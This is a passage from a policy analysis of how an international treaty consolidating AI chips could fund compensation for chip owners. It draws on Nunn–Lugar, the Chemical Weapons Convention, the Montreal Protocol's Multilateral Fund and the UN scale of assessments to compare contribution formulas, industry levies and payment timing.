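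The aid could free only the money that Russia would otherwise have spent on the same work. Suppose an American contractor charged $100 million for a job that Russian companies could have done for $40 million. If Russia would certainly have paid for the job without aid, the aid freed $40 million. If there was only a one-in-four chance that Russia would have paid for it, the expected amount freed was $10 million.

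Without the aid, Russia would probably have left much of the work undone in the early years. The government was months behind with salaries and might well have left old submarines in port and missiles in their silos. Paying in equipment and services also made diversion harder, but did not prevent it, as the Krasnoyarsk case shows. Appropriations for destroying strategic weapons in Russia averaged about $80 million a year, which would not have bought much of a new missile force.

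The objection became more convincing as Russia grew richer. By 2012 Russia could afford to do much of this work itself and apparently preferred to, which suggests that more of the American money was by then replacing Russian money. The United States should probably have asked Russia to pay a rising share from the mid-2000s.

A chip fund would be more exposed to this problem from the start, because it would pay cash to companies. A company that received $15,000 for an old chip could put the money toward a new one. Conditions on the payment would do little to prevent this, because the company could spend the fund's money on salaries and its own money on chips. Only the treaty's limits on new chips could stop the company from replacing the old ones.

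### How cooperation ended

In mid-2012 the United States sent Russia a draft extension of the umbrella agreement that kept most of the 1992 terms. In October Russian officials indicated that they would let the agreement expire. Russia could now pay for much of the work, and it did not want American contractors inside sensitive military sites. It also complained that American officials had extensive access to Russian facilities while Russians had no similar access in the United States.

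The Congressional Research Service notes that some American analysts thought this complaint was reasonable. But the Pentagon had little room to compromise, because its contracting rules required it to check how recipients used its equipment.

The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement let some work on nuclear materials continue, but it did not include Russia's Ministry of Defense, so American help with destroying missiles and securing warheads ended. American help with destroying chemical weapons also stopped. After Russia annexed Crimea, members of Congress questioned the remaining work, and in late 2014 Russia said it would no longer accept help with securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The following year Congress moved to bar the Energy Department from spending nonproliferation money in Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver.

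The program was still far from meeting several of its 2018 targets when the umbrella agreement ended. For example, it had eliminated only 55% of the mobile launchers it planned to. Russia could finish the work itself, but the United States lost the access that its funding had provided.

### When the owner has to pay

Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, instead requires each country to pay to destroy its own chemical weapons. The country also pays for inspectors to verify their storage and destruction, unless the treaty's executive council decides otherwise. The United States paid to destroy its own stockpile on these terms and finished in July 2023.

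Under a separate rule in the convention, a country that abandoned weapons in another country must pay to destroy them, so Japan has been financing the destruction of shells its army left in China during the Second World War. A similar rule for chips would make the United States, rather than Malaysia, pay to move or close an American company's data center in Malaysia. That would partly settle the earlier question of whether the host country or the owner's country should bear the losses.

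Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world. The possessor-pays rule required it to pay for their destruction, but Russia said it could not afford to. Other governments had good reasons to help, especially at Shchuch'ye, near the border with Kazakhstan, where a depot held artillery shells filled with nerve agent. Some of the shells were small enough to carry in a briefcase, and thieves could have moved them far more easily than a ballistic missile.

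The Pentagon received roughly $1 billion for chemical weapons destruction in Russia, and most of it went to a plant at Shchuch'ye. Construction began in March 2003, and the plant opened in March 2009, too late for Russia to meet its 2012 deadline. The plant was meant to destroy around 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent, at a little under $200,000 a tonne if it received nearly all the money. Germany led a group of European donors that built another plant at Gorny. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, after American help had ended, and appears to have paid for most of the program itself.

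Donors shared some of these costs through the Global Partnership. The G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, created it at its 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The United States pledged $10 billion over ten years, and the other members pledged up to $10 billion between them, including $2 billion from Russia for work on its own territory. The American pledge roughly matched what the United States was already spending, so most of the new money had to come from the other members.

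Each government in the partnership chose projects and paid for them from its own budget, with no common fund or committee to approve them. The members shared information in a working group and published an annual list of projects. Russia had to accept monitoring, exempt the aid from tax and give donors access to work sites. Britain managed several smaller donors' projects at Shchuch'ye, and Canada helped pay for a railway to carry the shells to the plant.

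By the State Department's count, the partnership had raised $21 billion by about 2015, slightly more than the original target. Letting governments choose their own projects probably helped, because each could show its voters a particular plant or railway. But nobody had to pay for an unpopular project. A chip fund that worked this way might find plenty of donors for a new monitored facility that carried their names, but few to pay the rent of small laboratories.

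In 2013, during a civil war, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Other countries provided money and equipment, and the United States destroyed the most dangerous chemicals on a ship outside Syria. The MIRI draft includes a similar option of moving chips abroad when a country leaves the treaty. Chips would be much easier to transport than nerve agent, so this method could suit a country where inspectors could not work safely.

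### What a chip treaty could borrow

Payment in services would work best for small owners. A fund could hire movers for a whole country, supply cameras and secure racks in bulk, and spare a university from paying a large invoice before it was reimbursed. Under Nunn–Lugar, Russia agreed to protect American contractors from most claims, but a laboratory is unlikely to accept the loss if movers drop an eight-chip server worth $280,000, so the fund would have to insure the equipment.

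Buying chips would suit owners who would rather leave the business than move. The uranium deal worked because the seller earned money on delivery and the buyer could sell a useful product. A chip fund should copy both features where it can, but its buyer should not be a cloud company, which might prefer to keep cheap computing capacity off the market.

Before building any monitored facility, the fund would need to know that chips would arrive. If it planned a site for 20,000 H100s and rents rose by 30%, as they did in early 2026, while the site was being built, owners would have a strong reason to send their chips elsewhere. The lesson from Krasnoyarsk is that the fund should get a binding promise from the chips' owners, inspect and seal the chips before construction starts, and require repayment if the chips disappear. Three audits a year with 30 days' notice would not be nearly enough for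 equipment that a van can carry away overnight.

Nunn–Lugar depended on Russia's need for money, which the main chip-owning countries do not share. In 1992 Russia could not afford to secure its weapons, so it accepted foreign inspectors in exchange for American aid. The largest American companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers this year, and China can compensate its own chip owners. Neither the United States nor China would open its most sensitive sites for a few billion dollars, even if its rival's legislature agreed to provide the money. Poorer countries might accept such an offer, but they have few of the chips.

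The treaty should therefore give inspectors the same access to every party, whether or not the fund pays that party. The end of Nunn–Lugar in Russia offers some support for this. American contractors lost their access in 2013, but Russia still had to admit the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors until it had destroyed its stockpile. American and Russian inspectors also kept visiting each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty, which gave both sides the same rights. Those visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

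## Formulas for dividing the contributions

Nunn–Lugar had no contribution formula because Congress paid for nearly all of it. A chip fund with several contributors would need one, and the obvious starting point is the UN scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN's regular budget. The Multilateral Fund already uses a version of it. But the scale follows national income, and AI chips are far more concentrated than income. If a fund collected money according to national income and paid it out according to chip ownership, much of the world would be compensating American technology companies.

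### The UN scale, step by step

A committee of experts recalculates the scale every three years. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) goes through the arithmetic for 2025 to 2027:

1. Statisticians convert each country's gross national income, roughly everything its residents earn, into dollars and work out its share of the world total. They do this once for 2020–2022 and again for 2017–2022.
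2. They subtract an eighth of the foreign debt of countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold, as if those countries repaid their debts over eight years. Then they recalculate all the shares.
3. They reduce the share of any country whose income per person is below the world average. The reduction is 80% of the percentage gap, so a country with a fifth of the average income gets 64% off. Countries above the average cover the difference, except the one at the ceiling.
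4. They raise very small shares to a floor of 0.001% and limit the least developed countries to 0.01% each.
5. They cut any share above 22% to that ceiling and spread the excess over most of the other members.
6. They average the results for the two periods.

The third step cuts India's share by about 66%, from 3.1% to just over 1%, because India's income per person is about 82% below the world average and the reduction is 80% of that gap. The last column of the table shows the scale that governments adopted in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024).

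| Country | Share of world income | After debt relief | After low-income relief | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.98% | 25.28% | 25.28% | 22.00% |
| China | 18.45% | 18.35% | 19.32% | 20.00% |
| Japan | 5.50% | 5.57% | 6.60% | 6.93% |
| Germany | 4.52% | 4.58% | 5.42% | 5.69% |
| United Kingdom | 3.17% | 3.21% | 3.80% | 3.99% |
| France | 3.06% | 3.10% | 3.67% | 3.86% |
| South Korea | 1.87% | 1.89% | 2.24% | 2.35% |
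| India | 3.15% | 3.11% | 1.05% | 1.11% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.97% | 0.98% | 1.16% | 1.22% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.55% | 0.57% |
| Malaysia | 0.39% | 0.36% | 0.31% | 0.33% |

Only the United States benefits from the 22% ceiling. The ceiling was just under 40% in 1946, and governments have lowered it several times since. On a $100 billion bill, it would save the United States $3.3 billion at the other members' expense. Japan and Germany pay shares about 26% larger than their shares of world income, because they help to cover both the American ceiling and the relief for poorer countries.

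China's share rose from 15.3% in the previous scale to 20.0%. Its economy had grown, and it had also crossed the low-income threshold in the 2020–2022 calculation, so it began paying for relief it used to receive. Averaged over the two periods, its income per person was $11,683, compared with $11,685 for the world. When a country is this close to the threshold, a small change in income or exchange rates can change its share a lot.

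Some committee members also object to the threshold. They complain that about a third of the low-income relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, and would like to concentrate it on poorer ones. A chip fund could do that without changing the rest of the formula.

Contributions for 2027 will depend on national incomes from 2022 and earlier. The committee has discussed annual updates since 1997, but many members prefer stable bills. A delay of a few years is tolerable for national income, but it would make a scale based on chips nearly useless, because buyers spent more on AI chips in 2025 than in the three previous years combined.

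For peacekeeping, the UN charges the five permanent members of the Security Council extra. The United States' rate for 2025 was 26.2% and China's was 23.8%, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. A chip treaty could add a similar surcharge for these two countries, which would lead the coalition in the MIRI draft. The surcharge raises both rates by the same 19%, so it would not change how the two divided a bill between themselves. It might also conflict with domestic law, since Congress has capped American peacekeeping payments at 25% whatever rate the UN sets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*.

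### How the Multilateral Fund adapts the scale

The Montreal Protocol uses the UN scale to divide two kinds of cost. Its parties, including developing countries, share the cost of the secretariat and meetings, which is about $6 million a year according to UNEP's *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025). The budget clause in the MIRI draft would cover similar expenses. The Multilateral Fund, which pays for compliance, charges only parties outside the Article 5 group of developing countries.

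For 2027 to 2029 there are 49 of them, listed in UNEP's *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026). They include Russia and Uzbekistan as well as the rich countries of Europe. Together they make up about 65% of the UN scale, so the fund has to raise their percentages to reach 100. The United States stays at 22%, and the others divide the remaining 78% in proportion to their UN shares, which add up to 42.8%:

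**Fund share = UN share × 78 ÷ 42.8**

Japan's 6.9% becomes 12.6%, and Germany's 5.7% becomes 10.4%. China, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates owe nothing.

This has been bearable because the sums have been small. Under UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*, new contributions for 2024 to 2026 came to $175 million a year, of which the United States owed $38.5 million and Japan $23.8 million. On a $100 billion chip bill, China would owe nothing and Japan would owe $12.6 billion, more than half as much as the United States, although American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

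China's exemption raises the shares of Japan and the European countries but not that of the United States, which is at the 22% ceiling either way. If China contributed, it would reach the ceiling too, and Japan's share would fall from 12.6% to 9.1%. Japan and Germany would therefore have a stronger financial reason than the United States to insist that China contribute to a chip fund, though Congress would presumably insist on it anyway.

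The fund also lets contributors keep some control over their money. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Multilateral Fund*, a contributor can count its own projects with developing countries toward its contribution, up to a fifth of the total. The United States could have spent up to $7.7 million of its $38.5 million contribution on projects it ran itself. The one-fifth limit was negotiated, and an early UNEP draft leaves the figure blank.

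A similar allowance for contributions in kind would suit a chip fund, because some contributors could more easily supply space in a monitored data center than cash. The fund should credit that space at cost. If an American facility could house a Malaysian laboratory's servers for $60 million but would normally charge $100 million, the United States should get credit for $60 million. The one-fifth limit on contributions in kind would stop donors from leaving unpopular projects without money, as they could in the Global Partnership.

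### Charging by compute held

Countries could instead pay in proportion to the AI chips they hold. This follows the principle that polluters should pay for pollution. Countries with the most chips create most of the risk that the treaty addresses, and they also earn the most from AI.

If the fund compensated every chip at the same rate, however, this formula would not shift any money between countries. A country with 10% of the chips would pay 10% of the bill and receive 10% of the payments, so it would lose only its share of the fund's administrative costs.

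Dividing contributions by chips held makes more sense when losses are uneven. Suppose two countries each hold a million H100-equivalents, and inspectors can verify what the first country's chips are doing but not the second's. The second has to switch its chips off and loses $8 billion. Each country contributes $4 billion to cover that loss, so the first has in effect insured the second. Both might have agreed to this beforehand, when neither knew whose chips the inspectors would be able to verify.

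Charging by compute also gives governments a reason to hide chips, at least those the fund won't pay them for. Suppose a country holds 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and none of its chips qualify for payment. Leaving 200,000 off its register would cut its contribution to a $100 billion bill by about $900 million. Using manufacturers' sales records would weaken that incentive, and so would basing contributions on each country's share of chips at a date before negotiations began. But old shares would overcharge countries whose share of the world's chips has since fallen.

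The fund would have to decide whether an American company's data center in Malaysia counts as American or Malaysian. Malaysia would be unlikely to agree to pay for chips it doesn't own, so ownership is probably a better basis for contributions than location.

### Charging by ability to pay or by benefit

The case for using national income is mostly practical. Governments have already accepted the UN figures, and a country can't lower its contribution by hiding a data center. Income is also a rough measure of what a government can afford. To match contributions more closely to ability to pay, a fund could drop the 22% ceiling, which would raise the American share to about 25%.

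The UN scale is based mainly on national income, which has little to do with who owns AI chips or who would lose them. On that scale, Japan would pay $6.9 billion of a $100 billion bill, and Brazil would pay $1.4 billion. Their governments would reasonably ask why their taxpayers should pay for hardware that Amazon and Microsoft bought.

Contributions could be divided according to how much each country benefits from consolidation. If consolidation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that could kill people everywhere, then Japan and Brazil gain from it even if they own no chips. The American reasoning behind Nunn–Lugar was similar.

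If contributions are based on benefit, each country's share depends heavily on how one measures that benefit. If every life counts equally, contributions should follow population. India and China would each pay around 18% and the United States about 4%, so India would pay sixteen times its share on the UN scale. Economists often measure a benefit by what people would be willing to pay for it, which rises with income. That would bring the shares back to roughly 25% for the United States, 18% for China and 3% for India. Rich countries would pay most of the bill under this second method, but it assumes that protecting an American is worth far more than protecting an Indian.

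Governments also disagree about how large the danger is. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away would say it gains almost nothing from consolidation, and nobody could prove it wrong. Even a worried government would have a reason to play down the danger during negotiations, because consolidation would make it safer whether or not it paid. The shared benefit is a good reason to ask many countries to contribute something, but it is a poor basis for calculating how much each should pay.

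### A levy on the industry

The fund could also charge companies directly, as the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds do. These funds compensate people harmed by spills from oil tankers when the damage exceeds what the shipowner has to pay. Their money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year in a member country. Governments report how much each company received, and the funds bill the companies.

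The rate changes with the expected claims. Suppose companies in member countries receive 1.5 billion tonnes of oil in a year, and the funds need $30 million. The levy is then two cents a tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million tonnes owes $200,000. In a year without serious spills, it might owe very little.

Legislatures don't have to vote on the money each year, and an industry that profits from the risky activity pays. But the precedent has a serious gap, because the two governments that matter most for AI chips have kept nearly all their oil companies out of the system. The United States never joined and relies on its own fund, financed largely by a tax on oil. China has applied the current treaty only to Hong Kong.

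A charge on AI chips could raise a lot of money while sales are high. If buyers spend $320 billion on chips in 2026, as the earlier projection assumes, each 1% charged would raise $3.2 billion, which is about the lowest estimate of the cost of moving the small clusters and securing the large sites. But a treaty strict enough to need a large fund might also stop most chip sales.

| Levy on the purchase price | Yearly revenue at $320 billion in sales | Yearly revenue if sales fall by 90% |
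|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 3% | $9.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 10% | $32 billion | $3.2 billion |

At the higher level of sales, a 10% levy would cover a $100 billion bill in just over three years. After a 90% fall in sales, it would take 31 years. The oil funds don't have this problem, because they pay for accidents in a trade that everyone expects to continue.

Each contributor's share also depends on whether the levy is a percentage of the price or a flat amount per unit of computing power. At the average price of about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, $320 billion would buy roughly 19 million of them, and a flat charge of $500 on each would raise about $9 billion. That charge would add 7% to the cost of Google's own chips but only about 1% to the cost of the chips Chinese companies buy, since they pay much more for the same capacity. A percentage levy would collect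 nearly six times as much per unit from the Chinese companies as from Google, so China would prefer the flat charge and Google would prefer the percentage.

Collecting the levy should be fairly easy, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. But Google and Amazon make chips for their own data centers, so there may be no sale to tax. The fund would have to charge the levy when a chip leaves the factory or enters a data center, and it would need an agreed price for chips that nobody sells.

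The fund could avoid the fall in sales by charging for the use of existing chips. At the rents assumed earlier, an H100-equivalent brings in about $14,000 a year, so a 1% levy would collect about $140 per chip. If a tenth of the 20 million chips had to stand idle and the owners of the rest paid the levy, the fund would raise about $2.5 billion a year. Christoph's proposal to auction permits for computing power would work similarly.

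Beyond the revenue, a good argument for a levy on use is that it would compensate the companies that had to stop running chips with money from those that benefited. When some chips have to stop, computing becomes scarcer, and the owners of chips that keep running can charge more. The levy would take part of that gain. But it would bring in money slowly, so the fund would still need contributions from governments in its first year or two.

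### The United States and China share $100 billion

Suppose the treaty costs chip owners in the United States and China $100 billion, and the two governments agree to split the whole bill in proportion to their UN shares. Those shares are 22 percent and 20.004 percent, which add up to 42.004 percent, so the United States pays 22/42.004 of the bill, or about $52 billion, and China pays about $48 billion.

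The result is very different if the two countries pay in proportion to their compute. Based on where large AI systems were in March 2025, the ratio of the United States' share to China's is 75 to 15, so the United States pays $83 billion and China pays $17 billion.

Each of these formulas looks defensible until one asks who receives the money. Most of the lost chips are American, so most of the compensation goes to American owners. A country's position depends on both sides of the account:

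**Net payment = share of contributions × total bill − compensation received by the country's owners**

If the two governments contribute on the UN scale and the fund pays by chips lost, China contributes $47.6 billion and its owners receive $16.7 billion. The other $30.9 billion goes to American owners. This $30.9 billion is more than forty times what China would pay toward a UN regular budget of $3.6 billion, its size in 2024. China would be paying its main rival's companies for hardware that American export rules had often prevented Chinese companies from buying.

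The transfer is larger if losses are assigned by ownership, which is the better measure of who would lose money. The next table uses the earlier estimates of each country's share of the world's AI capacity.

| Basis for the losses | American owners receive | Chinese owners receive | China's net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, 75 to 15 | $83.3 billion | $16.7 billion | $30.9 billion |
| Ownership with the most smuggling, 79 to 14 | $84.9 billion | $15.1 billion | $32.6 billion |
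| Ownership with the least smuggling, 79 to 7 | $91.9 billion | $8.1 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Official ownership, 79 to 6 | $92.9 billion | $7.1 billion | $40.6 billion |

China would thus have a good reason to declare smuggled chips if the fund accepted them. Its net payment would also be smaller if the fund reimbursed purchase prices, since China's official chips account for about 13% of the world's spending on chips. If the Americans' share of the remaining spending matches their share of the remaining capacity, Chinese owners would receive about $15 billion and China's net payment would be about $32 billion. China would still be a net payer under any plausible way of counting the chips.

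Including the other UN members would reduce China's net payment but make the overall result stranger, because countries such as Japan, Germany and Brazil would provide most of the money for American companies. Suppose the $100 billion loss is spread over all the world's chips and every country contributes on the UN scale. The United States pays $22 billion and American chip owners receive about $79 billion, a gain of $57 billion. China's net payment falls to between $6 billion and $13 billion. All other countries together contribute $58 billion and get back $7 billion to $14 billion.

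### Limiting who can claim

The Multilateral Fund avoids this result because most of its contributors cannot claim from it. American chemical companies paid for their own conversion, and the fund spent its money in developing countries. A chip fund could restrict its recipients in the same way.

In the example with the 75-to-15 split, suppose only Chinese owners can claim. The bill falls from $100 billion to $16.7 billion, of which the United States pays $8.7 billion and China pays $7.9 billion on the UN scale. China no longer pays American companies, but the United States now pays Chinese owners. American owners have to absorb their $83 billion loss or ask their own government for help.

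A simpler solution is for each of the two governments to compensate the owners in its own country, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each country to pay for destroying its own weapons. The United States would decide how much to pay Amazon, China would decide how much to pay its own companies, and neither government would pay the other. The fund would cover only owners in other countries, whose losses were $7 billion to $14 billion of the $100 billion lost worldwide.

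The formulas are easier to live with when the bill is that small. The next table divides a pool of $10 billion.

| Formula | United States | China | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale, all members | $2.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Multilateral Fund's rule | $2.2 billion | $0 | $1.3 billion | $0 |
| Share of world income | $2.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
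| Share of world population | $0.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| UN scale, United States and China only | $5.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Compute owned, United States and China only | $8.5–9.2 billion | $0.8–1.5 billion | $0 | $0 |

The UN scale for all members is probably the easiest formula to agree on. But the United States would pay only 22% of the pool while its companies own most of the chips, and some poor countries would be paying for other countries' data centers. A surcharge on the two leading AI powers, like the one for peacekeeping, would partly correct the low US share. The fund could also exempt the poor countries without adding much to anyone else's bill, since India would pay about $110 million and the least developed countries at most $1 million each.

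Chip owners should probably contribute too. A 1% levy on chip sales would raise the $10 billion in a little over three years if sales stayed at $320 billion, and a 1% levy on the use of chips that kept running would raise it in about four. Either levy would be a small cost for the industry, and American companies would pay a larger share of the total than the American government would under the UN scale.

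If each government deals with its own owners, a government might decide to pay them nothing. Owners who expect no compensation have more reason to hide their chips, and hidden chips are a danger to every other party. The treaty could set a minimum that each government must pay its small owners, perhaps the moving costs and depreciation that the fund would have covered elsewhere. The largest companies wouldn't need the same guarantee, since inspectors already know where their data centers are.

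## Whether the money arrives, and when

A contribution formula sets each government's share, but a fund cannot pay anyone until governments agree on a total and send the money. Governments negotiate the Multilateral Fund's total every three years, in talks called a replenishment. The talks for 2027 to 2029 took a year and produced little more than half of TEAP's lowest estimate. That would be too slow for a chip fund that had to meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline.

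### From $1.23 billion to $695 million

In November 2025 the parties agreed in Nairobi on what TEAP should study, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *MOP37*. TEAP published its first estimate in May 2026, and delegates spent a week questioning it in Bangkok in July. Its final estimate was $1.23–1.69 billion. On 7 November 2026, in Kigali, the parties settled on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of that is new money and the other $335 million is carried over.

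The previous total was a record $965 million.

| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contributions | $525 million | $360 million | −31% |
| Carried over and other sources | $440 million | $335 million | −24% |
| Total | $965 million | $695 million | −28% |

At a 22% share, the American contribution would fall from $38.5 million a year to $26.4 million.

The carried-over money accounts for only part of the gap. Even with it, governments would have had to make $895 million in new contributions to reach TEAP's lowest estimate, and they agreed to 40% of that.

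Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that contributors thought the estimate was too high. TEAP had followed its instructions and measured the required cuts from each country's baseline, which can be well above what the country now uses. For example, a country with a baseline of 100 tonnes a year and a new limit of 90 might already use only 80. TEAP's method would still count the cost of eliminating 10 tonnes, even though the country needs no money to meet the limit. TEAP also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it, and acknowledged that this was optimistic. The United States complained that TEAP was pricing "maximalist" scenarios.

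Contributors' best argument was the unspent money. Australia and the United States said the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand objected to the large rollover that followed. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, totaling $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the 2024–2026 budget, so slow approvals are probably one reason the money built up.

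China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the total to match the needs TEAP had identified. An unspent balance can mean that governments are slow to write plans, even if they will need the money later. Developing countries must finish phasing out HCFCs by the start of 2030, and this is the last funding round before that deadline. TEAP already expects them to need $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030 to 2032, as allAfrica reports, and any work the fund postpones now would add to that.

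Donors also had less to give. Pledges to the GEF for 2026 to 2030 had reached only about $4.4 billion when allAfrica published *Global Biodiversity Fund Receives $60 Million in New Pledges*. The previous four-year round raised a record $5.3 billion, according to EnviroNews Nigeria.

The Ozone Secretariat called the Kigali package "adequate". Many delegates disagreed, saying it did not reflect developing countries' growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency had recommended roughly repeating the earlier $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

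Both views may be right, because the package is probably adequate for the fund's recent pace but too small for the pace that TEAP thinks compliance requires. If the whole $335 million was left over from the 2024–2026 budget, the fund used about $630 million in those three years, and $695 million would let it spend slightly more. But TEAP's lowest estimate implies that spending would have to nearly double.

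### From a promise to cash

Governments can also agree on a total and then fail to pay it, though contributors to the Multilateral Fund have paid well over 90% of what they've agreed to since 1991. Russia and other former Soviet states, whose economies were collapsing when the fund opened, owe much of the older debt. But the carry-over in past replenishments has included some unpaid contributions, so a carried-over balance isn't necessarily cash the fund has received.

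Funds that rely on pledges have a more uneven record. A pledge only expresses intent, and becomes a contribution when both sides sign an agreement, according to the World Bank's *GCFF Trustee Report* (2026). The report covers a facility that helps countries hosting refugees. Donors to the facility had paid all but about $3 million of the $1.07 billion they had promised.

Larger funds can wait years for their money. When the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had converted 8% of its pledges from late 2025 into agreements, it had converted 86% of those from 2022. In September 2025 it still classed $1.7 billion of its expected money as uncertain.

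The United States is the biggest risk for most international funds because it is usually the biggest contributor. It pledged $6 billion in two rounds to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, but had paid $2 billion when the Trump administration cancelled the rest in early 2025.

In June 2025 the White House asked Congress to take back $437 million that it had already approved for international organizations and programs. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) reports that the request would have eliminated U.S. funding for the protocol. The United States had provided about a quarter of the money in the protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991.

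Congress approved the package in July. It dropped a cut to AIDS programs but kept the $437 million cut, which took almost all of that account's money for the year. Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* reports that early in 2026 both houses agreed to fund UN programs that the White House had wanted to eliminate. American money for an international program can disappear and return within a year. The United States took part in the talks on the new replenishment, but Congress must still approve each payment.

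### What an assessed contribution can compel

A government that doesn't pay an assessed contribution still owes the money, whereas it can usually drop a voluntary pledge without owing anything. But owing the money doesn't guarantee that a government will pay. In early February 2026, the United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2.2 billion, more than 95% of what all members owed. Secretary-General António Guterres had just warned of "imminent financial collapse".

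The UN's financial rules made the shortage worse. They required the UN to credit members for money it had budgeted but not spent, even when the reason was that members had never paid. A chip fund could avoid this by returning only cash it had received.

The UN's main sanction for nonpayment is Article 19 of its Charter, under which a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal the contributions due for the preceding two full years. The threat of losing a vote can persuade a legislature to pay something. In 1999, the US Congress paid just enough to keep the American vote.

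Governments have been reluctant to use the rule against a great power. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East, although the International Court of Justice had advised that these were legitimate UN expenses. The General Assembly avoided deciding whether the Soviet Union could vote by holding almost no votes that session. The United States gave up trying to enforce the rule the following year.

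Interest is a milder penalty. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, charges 3% a year on contributions more than three months late and 6% after six months. On those terms, a government that owed a chip fund $660 million on 1 January would owe about $25 million in interest by the end of the year. Borrowing the same amount for a year at 4% would cost about as much, so a government short of money would have little reason to hurry.

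Many countries pay late even when the sums are small. By mid-May 2026, parties to the UN climate convention still owed €24.3 million of that year's €41.1 million core budget, and 148 of them had not paid in full, according to the UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol does not charge interest or take away votes when a contributor misses a payment. The United States pays into the Multilateral Fund from a budget account for voluntary contributions, even though the fund calculates each country's share from the UN scale of assessments. Countries that break the protocol's limits on chemicals can face much stronger measures. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with them, the first time they had done this to any country.

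Developing countries have some protection if the money doesn't arrive. Under Article 5 of the Protocol, a country can give notice that it can't comply because the promised funding was inadequate. The parties must then decide what to do, and can't start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. This gives contributors a reason to pay, because unpaid contributions could delay the phase-out they want.

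A chip treaty should be more careful with that rule. A factory that uses HCFCs for another year does limited harm, but a year's delay in consolidating a large cluster could defeat the treaty's purpose. It would be safer to keep registration and inspection compulsory even if the money is late or never arrives, and to let owners postpone only expensive steps, such as moving a small cluster.

Payments from industry also need to be compulsory. The Cali Fund invites companies that profit from genetic data to help pay for conservation and aims to raise $1 billion a year. Almost a year after its launch, it had received $1,000, according to Devex's *The problem with 'zombie funds'*. A levy on chips would be much easier to collect if governments required companies to pay it before installing or running the chips.

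### A year of talks and a 120-day deadline

If the MIRI draft's 120 days for moving every covered cluster into a declared facility had started when the Nairobi meeting closed on 7 November 2025, they would have ended on 7 March 2026. TEAP did not publish its first cost estimate until May, two months later, and governments did not agree on a total until eight months after the March date.

Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $33 billion for Ukraine and related needs, and 23 days later he signed a law providing about $40 billion. A treaty against superintelligence might create the same urgency, especially if it followed a frightening accident. But the fund would need several legislatures to act at the same time, and a legislature that waited for its next annual budget could miss the deadline by many months.

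National governments could pay their own compute owners first and then claim the money back from the fund. This would work for Japan or Germany, but a poorer government might not have the cash. The arrangement would also move the risk of non-payment onto the governments that cooperated fastest. UN peacekeeping already has this problem. Countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal supply troops and then wait for reimbursement, and the UN has often owed them large sums because bigger financial contributors paid late.

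The alternative is to arrange the money before the treaty takes effect. The examples below use a fund of $3 billion, roughly the lowest estimate for moving the world's small clusters and securing the large sites. On the UN scale, the American share would be $660 million.

### Prepaid capital

Governments could deposit the whole sum in advance. The treaty could require this before it enters into force, so that the 120 days would not begin until the account was full. The World Bank's charter had a weaker condition, taking effect only after governments responsible for at least 65% of the planned capital had signed.

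The cost is modest. A group of governments that borrowed $3 billion at 4% would pay $120 million a year in interest, and the fund could earn most of that back by holding short-term government debt until owners sent in their claims. The political obstacle is larger, because legislatures would have to approve money for a treaty that might never take effect, though a refund clause would help.

Requiring the money to be deposited before the treaty takes effect would prevent donors from defaulting on it later, but any large donor could delay the whole treaty by paying late. If the danger seemed urgent, a late deposit would be a bad reason to leave chips unmonitored. Requiring a smaller total, perhaps $500 million, would cover registration and the earliest moves and give a slow legislature less power over the start date.

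### Promissory notes

A promissory note is a government's written promise to pay a fixed amount when the fund asks for it. The note earns no interest, and the fund cashes it in stages as its bills arrive. The Multilateral Fund has long accepted notes, and Germany has often paid this way.

Promissory notes suit a fund that knows roughly how much it will need but not when. Donors keep their cash for longer, but the fund loses the interest it would have earned on a deposit. If the fund can collect the money within a few days of demanding it, a note is nearly as useful as cash during the 120 days. A note paid in equal parts over six years would be little use.

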